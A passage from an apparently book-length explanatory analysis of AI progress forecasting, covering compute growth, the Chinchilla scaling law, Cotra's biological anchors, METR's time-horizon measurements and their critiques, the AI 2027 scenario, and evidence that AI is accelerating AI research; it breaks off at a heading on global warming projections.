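Training runs grow because developers spend more on them and because each dollar buys more computing. Multiplying the growth in spending (3.5) by the growth in computing per dollar (1.49) gives about 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth comes from spending. Kurzweil's trend was in computing per dollar, so it could continue on a fixed budget, but most of the recent growth in training compute required higher spending.

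Only the growth in computing power from newly sold chips has slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. At this rate, each quarter's chips still have about 25% more computing power than the previous quarter's. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

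Training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only by using a larger share of it. That can continue for some time, because a single run uses a small part of the supply, but it has to end eventually.

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers need less compute to reach the same result. It is the hardest of these trends to measure, because nobody sells it and how fast it appears to improve depends on the task. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that it grows 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. Forecasters multiply this growth by the growth in training compute to get the growth in "effective compute".

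Even the fivefold figure is less certain for recent models. Leading developers have published little about their training runs since early 2025. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Some well-known models also fell below the trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes this to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

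### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is its average prediction error, and scaling laws describe how the loss falls as the model and its training data grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with it:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

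Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and D is the number of training tokens. Training compute is roughly 6ND. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove, because text is never fully predictable.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives it a loss of about 1.94. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would take a hundred times the compute and have a loss of about 1.81. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so this improvement raises the typical value of p from 14% to 16%.

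A forecaster can't tell from those two numbers whether the larger model can write a working program. The loss is an average over all text, so the step that decides whether a proof is correct counts no more than a comma. Small improvements can also add up to a large change in ability. If a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. So even when a scaling law is accurate, a forecaster needs separate evidence to connect loss with ability.

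### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report in which she tried to supply the missing threshold. She defined transformative AI as AI that would make the economy grow ten times faster, and discussed the method at length in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

Cotra first asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. She had no direct way to find out, so she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. Another was the computation that all animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, which is more than 10¹⁷ times the compute used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.

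The central anchors assumed a neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain. Training compute is then

operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The seconds per example depend on how long it takes to find out whether the model did well. For example, a model that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and needs 10¹³ examples would take 10²⁸ operations to train if each attempt can be judged after a second, and about 10³³ if judging takes a day. Cotra estimated the number of examples by extending a scaling law far beyond the models used to fit it.

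She then divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains. Next she used trends in spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency to project how much effective compute a developer could afford each year. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year was the probability that a developer could afford the required compute by then.

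Ajeya Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Her overall best guess was similar, with a median of about 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* notes that her conservative assumptions gave 2090 and her aggressive ones 2040. Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran Open Philanthropy, defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, arguing that it set rough bounds on the date.

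One reader of *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing Cotra's report, compared the report to a climate model and said other methods were like extending a line through past temperatures. The comparison fits the report's structure, which splits a hard question into parts that researchers can study separately. But nobody could check the most important part, the compute threshold for transformative AI, against any past case.

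### How the model has fared

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median estimate earlier, to about 2040, mainly because she had lowered the threshold for a transformative system. She had imagined that such a system would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, above all scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. This seemed to need a smaller model, trained on shorter tasks. The Chinchilla law was a reason to expect a later date, because it implied that a brain-sized model would need more data than she had assumed.

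In "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)" (*Planned Obsolescence*, 2026), Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. She wrote that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend she could extrapolate to rule this out.

The most useful check on the 2020 report is to compare its inputs with later data. Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) does this by relying on John Crox's 2025 review of a successor to Cotra's model. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year. Crox put the actual rate at 10.7 times, using Epoch AI's data and projections. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

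Cotra was nearly right about spending and chip prices. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered this figure because she thought progress on narrow, well-defined tests would overstate progress on a transformative task. Later research suggested that efficiency instead improves faster on harder tasks, where researchers have not yet found the easy improvements. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this component.

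When Crox put the newer numbers into the successor model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030. Alexander finds the match with current opinion encouraging, but it is weak confirmation because current opinion is itself a forecast. The data have tested the model's inputs but not yet its threshold.

Several critics had attacked the threshold from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that biological comparisons are no guide to what an artificial system needs, and that some new method would make the calculation irrelevant. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) develops the first point. A rough estimate from five inputs can be good to within a factor of five if each input is good to within a factor of two, but careful multiplication doesn't help if one input is unrelated to the answer. The post gives the example of the evolution anchor, most of which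 is computation by nematode worms. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that the central ones alone give nearly the same date. Using only the central anchors avoids the problem with the evolution anchor, but the forecast then depends entirely on a comparison with the brain, which is also unproven.

When growth is this fast, the threshold affects the forecast date less than one might expect. If the requirement is k times higher than a forecaster thought and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the date moves back by ln k/ln g years. An error of 100,000 times, about the difference between a second and a day per example, moves the date by nine years at Cotra's growth rate and five at Crox's. The two minorities at Vinge's workshop disagreed by a factor of ten million, which amounted to nearly half a century when hardware doubled every two years but would amount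 to seven years at growth of 10.7 times a year.

This is the best argument for the method, but it depends on growth continuing until compute reaches the threshold. If effective compute only doubled each year, the same 100,000-fold error would shift the forecast by almost 17 years. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's conclusion largely restated the assumption that cheap computing would keep growing. The objection is reasonable for the later dates in her distribution.

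### Limits of money, power and time

In the short run, growth in compute is about as predictable as anything in technology, because much of the new capacity is already under construction. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, takes about two years to build. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre now has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that a Meta site will reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Forecasters can check short-run projections against such construction plans, much as Moore checked in 1965 that the components he was forecasting would fit on the chip.

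The planned sites also suggest a slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record size for a single data centre had been doubling every seven months. At that pace it would roughly quadruple between November 2026 and January 2028, but the Meta site is only about 2.5 times as large as today's largest. Another company could still build a bigger one by then, but it would have to start soon.

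Power demand has grown nearly as fast as compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI expects to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. A gigawatt of capacity costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so ten more gigawatts would cost OpenAI's suppliers around $380 billion.

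Developers have also made training runs about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. They have little reason to go beyond about nine months, because a rival who started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake them. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* projects that they will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, the annual growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

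Money is probably the firmest limit on growth in computing power. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. With chips improving by 49% a year, that is enough for total computing power to grow 2.5 times a year, which matches the sales data. Leading AI developers have grown faster by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15 to 20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. If they began with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total grew 2.6 times a year, they would need every AI chip in the world in less than four years.

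After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry did, which would require total AI investment to grow about 2.7-fold each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, well over a tenth of the world's economic output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI were already speeding up the economy dramatically.

Opinions differ on how soon these limits will matter. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at five large technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, but in August it judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. An earlier study for Google DeepMind, described in Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*, found that the obstacles to growth until 2030 could probably be overcome. These judgments are compatible if the limits begin to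 matter around the end of the decade. Even then compute would keep growing, because companies that spent the same amount every year would still be adding better chips to the ones they already had.

In 2022 Cotra expected the spending boom to end in the 2040s or 2050s, when developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was already spending on compute at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, though that figure includes more than training.

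### What slower growth would do to ability

Whitfill and colleagues tried to work out how much a slowdown in compute would delay more capable AI. They measured ability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The second equation has the same form as the earlier model of AI research, with experimental compute in place of researchers and β in place of b. If E grows at a steady rate g, the growth rate of A settles at (λ/β)g, because E^λ and A^β grow equally fast only at that rate.

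Whitfill and colleagues then add two observations, that time horizons and compute each grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, it follows that

growth rate of Y = ε(1 + λ/β)g

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Since ε, λ and β are constants, growth in ability is proportional to growth in compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, a time horizon that used to double every seven months will double every fourteen.

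OpenAI's own forecast of its spending on compute shows growth slowing from about 2028. If that forecast holds, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time is projected to arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they require falls after the slowdown. If each doubling takes seven months longer than before, a milestone four doublings away is delayed by just over two years, and one twelve doublings away by seven.

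The two constant growth rates are weak evidence that compute causes ability, because anything else that grew exponentially over those years, such as the number of AI researchers, would fit as well. Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart for the same reason. Whitfill and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. Within each family, time horizon rose with training compute along a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and the delays grew longer when they allowed for that.

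This is evidence that more training compute produces more ability, but it doesn't test the other half of the argument, that algorithmic progress slows when growth in experimental compute slows. The two halves contribute about equally under the values Whitfill and colleagues use in an appendix, so if algorithms kept improving at the old rate, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of time horizons by only about a quarter.

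Whitfill and colleagues' model also makes experimental compute the only input to research, so adding more AI researchers could not speed up progress. They state that this excludes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, so the delays they project apply only if no such explosion happens.

Recent evidence has cast doubt on the assumption of a constant rate. Cotra, who works at METR, which measures time horizons, notes that these doubled about every three and a half months during 2025, twice as fast as the long-run trend. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold that year, the same as the year before. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Ability can apparently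 speed up when compute growth does not. One change of method in six years doesn't make the compute trend useless, but it shows that the relationship between compute and ability can change.

### From ability to transformation

Newer forecasts use a measured ability instead of a comparison with brains. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimates when AI will be so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's original model set the required compute from measured time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The new threshold is closer to the outcome being forecast than a count of nematodes was, but forecasters still have to decide how long a time horizon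 would be enough.

The evidence behind compute-based forecasts is strongest for their first steps. Data on chip sales and prices come largely from company accounts, and prediction error has fallen in a regular pattern as compute has increased. There are some measurements of how ability changes with compute, mostly on software tasks and over a few years. The level of ability that would transform the economy is an assumption in all of these forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that compute-based models now centre on the 2030s, and call for independent tests as demanding as those for climate models.

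The same report cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, which can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. The rest reflects beliefs about how quickly employers, customers and governments would adopt such machines, and data on training compute can't show whether those beliefs are right.

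## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete

Forecasts based on training compute need a way to relate computing power to what AI can do. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, offers one called the time horizon, which rates an AI model by how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks the model can complete. In March 2025 METR reported that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and its chart became the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially. However, the horizon is a statistical estimate, unlike computing power or the price of a solar panel, and within 14 months METR had almost no tasks hard enough to measure the best models.

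### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) begins with 170 tasks designed to test skills in research and software engineering. They take a person anywhere from seconds to many hours. Each comes with full instructions and a scoring program that checks whether the attempt succeeded.

METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. When a task has too few successes, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%.

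Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists figures from METR's data file. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, the 50% horizon was about 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon about 49 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve, which puts the model's predicted chance of success at 77% on a one-hour task and 37% on a ten-hour task. It would also put the 99% horizon at under a minute, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few broken ones could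 ruin the result.

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, five hours. An employee who already knows the project might need less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's even chance of success is an average across five-hour tasks, and its chance on each one varies. When GPT-5 attempted tasks close to its own horizon, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

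### A faster trend from the same models

In January 2026 METR expanded the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, people had been timed on only five of those 31. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

METR's new estimates were lower for older models and higher for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because METR changed the tasks rather than because developers released better models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested the models from before 2023, so the long-run trend could still depend on the choice of tasks.

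A forecaster could therefore choose from three doubling times, depending on where the trend line started. The table shows where each would put the time horizon 13 months after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 4.9 hours.

| Start of the trend line | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 40 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | more than 100 hours |

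Ajeya Cotra made a forecast of this kind on 14 January 2026. She extrapolated the long-run trend, allowed for some recent acceleration, and gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that these numbers already looked much too conservative, because METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, which meant the horizon had more than doubled in two and a half months.

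Cotra had extrapolated correctly from a trend that no longer held. The 2023 line would have given her a more accurate forecast, but she had good reason not to rely on it, because it was based on fewer models and a shorter period. In Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology prices, a shorter record likewise means a larger error in the estimated drift.

### When the tasks ran out

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The central estimate in the data file is 17.4 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55. METR also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

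The interval is so wide because fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks of about that length and longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that none of METR's tasks took longer than 30 hours. For a model that can do most of them, the estimate depends on results from a few long tasks, and much of the curve is extrapolated beyond the data.

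METR's next set of tasks included more open-ended work and some tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months.

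A working week is 40 hours, the top of Cotra's range, though the new tasks make the comparison inexact. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already spending a sizeable share of their compute on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Doubling every 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not begun by November.

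### A test of the logistic curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. METR had dismissed logistic curves because it saw no sign of growth slowing. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading models and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was on 6 June 2025.

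That date implies a ceiling. Their curve is

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. At the inflection point σ equals one half, so the ceiling is exactly twice the horizon on that date. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, and so a ceiling of about 3.4 hours.

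METR had already published an estimate above that ceiling in December 2025, when it put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours. But the interval for that estimate started at less than two hours, and Ge and colleagues' data ended with a model from November. METR's January revision raised the estimates for recent models, so a fair test should raise the ceiling too. Interpolating between the revised figures for o3 and GPT-5 gives a ceiling of about 5.4 hours. The entire interval for Claude Mythos Preview is above 5.4 hours, and the central estimate is more than three times as high.

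The curve failed partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimised the squared error in minutes, so missing by ten minutes counted the same for a model with a three-hour horizon as for one with a horizon of a few seconds. The fit therefore depended almost entirely on the latest few models, whose horizons happened to rise in a roughly straight line during 2025. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal proportional errors. Ge and colleagues report a much smaller error for their curve than for METR's, but they acknowledge the comparison is unfair because the curves were fitted to different targets and theirs has more parameters.

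They also proposed a mechanism in their second model, which treats ability as the product of two logistic curves, one for the underlying language model and one for training it to reason at length. The first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the second was due to pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays near METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. But the measured horizon rose above both the combined curve and the exponential before they were due to separate. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute horizon in February 2025 had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about four hours by April 2026, less than half the lower end of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview.

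In the model's general form, ability is a product of k logistic curves, each growing at rate 1 at first. The overall growth rate starts at k and drops by 1 as each component levels off, so with a fixed set of components, growth can only slow down. Steady exponential growth requires new components to keep arriving, and Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether they will. Kurzweil's cascade of technologies also relied on new ones arriving, without establishing that they would.

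They presented all this as a competing hypothesis, not a firm forecast, and said that continued exponential growth was also plausible. The later measurements refute the ceiling they fitted but not the broader claim that some ceiling exists. That claim is hard to test because a defender can attribute any further growth to a new breakthrough.

### What a doubling means

In a LessWrong post of February 2026, Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's data, including steady exponential growth, faster growth and eventual levelling off. All four fit the past data about equally well, but their forecasts diverged, much as those of the exponential and logistic curves in the first section did.

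The pace of past growth is better established. METR treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in them and found that the horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the slope of the line stays the same. At a doubling time of 131 days, an error of 2.3 times shifts the date of any milestone by about five months. An error that grew with the length of the task would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, it would have underestimated the length of long tasks compared with short ones. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

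A steady slope is informative only if each doubling represents a similar gain in ability, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it doesn't always. They reanalysed the 228 tasks with a model that estimates each task's difficulty from how 26 AI models did on it, instead of assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The straight line was about right for most task lengths, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

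The flat stretch mostly affects GPT-4-era models, so some of the growth in those years may have required less improvement than the chart suggests. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon grew exponentially. When they plotted their own estimates of ability on a suitable scale, the result was almost identical to METR's chart.

Their finding matters more for the future, because nobody knows how difficulty rises with length for tasks longer than 30 hours. If a two-month project is hardly more difficult for an AI than a one-month project, horizons could shoot up while ability improves at its usual pace. Horizons could also stall while ability keeps improving, if long projects need skills that short ones don't, such as noticing after three weeks that the original plan was wrong. Extrapolating to month-long tasks means assuming that neither happens.

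### How AI 2027 used the trend

The most widely read forecast to rely on time horizons is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. It describes AI systems that take over AI research during 2027 and soon become superintelligent. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

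Rather than only extending METR's line, the authors gave substantial weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then becomes infinite at a fixed date, as the population does in von Foerster's equation. If the first doubling takes four months, that date is 40 months away.

The table shows how much the assumption matters, starting from a horizon of five hours and a doubling time of four months.

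| Length of task | Months needed, constant doubling time | Months needed, each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 20 | 17 |
| One working year | 35 | 24 |
| Ten working years | 48 | 29 |
| A hundred working years | 61 | 32 |

The assumption about the shape of the curve brings the forecast date forward by three months for a month-long task and by almost two and a half years for a task of a hundred working years. It also makes the choice of threshold look unimportant, because the length of task AI can complete grows from a month to a hundred working years in only 15 months. Forecasters who disagree widely about how long a horizon would be transformative could therefore agree closely on the date, but only because they share that assumption.

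There are two main arguments that the horizon will grow faster than exponentially. One is that AI will speed up AI research, which is the feedback loop Good described. The other is that an AI able to do everything a person can do, over any period, would have no finite horizon, so if AI ever matches people in this way, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. The second argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the faster growth begins, and a model that starts it immediately will give much earlier dates than one that starts it in ten years.

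The measurements don't clearly support continuous acceleration. METR fitted both a hyperbola and an exponential to its data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. Growth has sped up since, but a one-time increase in the growth rate, such as the one that followed the first models trained to reason at length, would explain this just as well as a steadily shrinking doubling time. A doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR had estimated for the period since 2024. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so this is only weak evidence against further acceleration.

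At first, the scenario predicted faster progress than was measured. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started by tdo (2025), one commenter read the scenario's faster-than-exponential line as reaching four hours by the end of 2025, apparently at 80% reliability. The best measured 80% horizon at that point was 66 minutes, for GPT-5.2. Claude Mythos Preview reached about three hours in April 2026, but by then the line had risen above four hours.

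The authors have since changed their dates more than once. In December 2025 they published a new model that put full automation of coding several years later than the original had. In the first quarter of 2026 they moved the date earlier, by more than a year in one member's case. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is good practice, but changes this large within one quarter suggest that the date depends heavily on the latest few measurements, and anyone planning around it should expect it to move again.

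### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

One test of the feedback argument is whether developers that use AI heavily are progressing faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempted this test with access to confidential company data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. On this evidence, the scenario's forecast of research progress was too slow, even though it overestimated the growth of time horizons.

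METR measured the pace of AI progress with an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The index estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so a model gains more from passing a test that most others fail. It doesn't run out of tasks as easily as a single collection does, because Epoch AI can keep adding harder tests. But its points have no everyday meaning, whereas a reader can picture a task that takes a week.

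Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. If training compute and better algorithms each normally contribute half of progress, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, or two and a half times as fast if they normally contribute two thirds. Algorithmic research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. Where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace initially required four to nine times the labour and now requires perhaps ten, because the easier discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI multiplies their work by about 12.

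She adds in her subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on b, the measure of how quickly discoveries get harder from the section on population growth. One doubling of pace at one company over one year isn't enough to establish the value of b. Outsiders also can't check the finding properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

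### From test tasks to real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks require no knowledge of earlier conversations and no cooperation with colleagues, and a program can score the results. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so progress on these tasks may overstate progress on other work.

METR tested this in its November update with tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall when testing six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee,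 including the two with the highest scores on its index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use inside the companies to estimate how much longer horizons are on METR's scale than in real work. He estimated from index scores that the best model on 1 September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (roughly 9 minutes). The ratios fell to 33 and 41 when he compared the same models on both scales.

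Part of the difference may come from requiring 80% reliability. As critics told Naam, some real tasks are impossible. Suppose that 15% of requests fail regardless of length, because the instructions are unclear or a file is missing. A model would then have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5, this alone would cut the 80% horizon from 49 minutes to about 8. That would explain a sixfold difference, but not a 33-fold one unless more than 15% of requests were impossible. If a fifth were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon at all.

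Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A fixed share of impossible tasks wouldn't explain this, because it would lower the horizon without slowing its growth. Employees might have given better models harder work of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Four months is also a short period. But if the slower growth continues, dates based on METR's line will be too early for most kinds of work, even if the line stays straight.

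### The comparison with the Keeling Curve

In February 2026 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compared METR's time-horizon chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air that Charles David Keeling began at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. According to Nguyen and Fithian's summary of his argument, the Keeling Curve showed carbon dioxide rising rapidly and helped guide the world's response, and METR's chart could do the same for the risks of AI.

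This is a fair description of the chart's influence. METR's chart reduced a confusing series of product announcements to one line that was easy to read. Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to start a campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. The chart became influential much faster than Keeling's record did.

METR's measurements and Keeling's carbon dioxide record are less alike as evidence. Keeling measured a physical quantity, and a part per million meant the same thing in 1958 as it does today. METR's estimates depend on which tasks it chooses, and one revision more than halved its figure for a version of GPT-4. Keeling's instruments could also measure any concentration the air was likely to reach, whereas METR needed a new set of tasks in less than two years. Scientists can check the carbon dioxide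 record against independent stations around the world. But to study whether AI is speeding up its own development, the most important recent question about AI, METR had to rely on one company's data and could publish only part of what it saw.

Physicists also already had a theory of why the rising carbon dioxide in the Keeling Curve would warm the planet, and could estimate by how much. No comparable theory connects a time horizon of a month or a year to faster economic growth or a loss of human control. Steinhardt's comparison would be stronger if researchers could establish such a connection, for example by showing that companies whose AI has longer horizons on real work also produce more with the same staff.

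## Global warming projections

Projections of global warming start from the physics of heat, so they don't depend on extending a temperature trend. Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the planet would warm from added carbon dioxide more than sixty years before Charles David Keeling began measuring the gas's rise. Projections also require an estimate of how much carbon dioxide people will emit, and making that estimate is much more like forecasting the price of solar panels.

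### Warming calculated before anyone had clearly observed it

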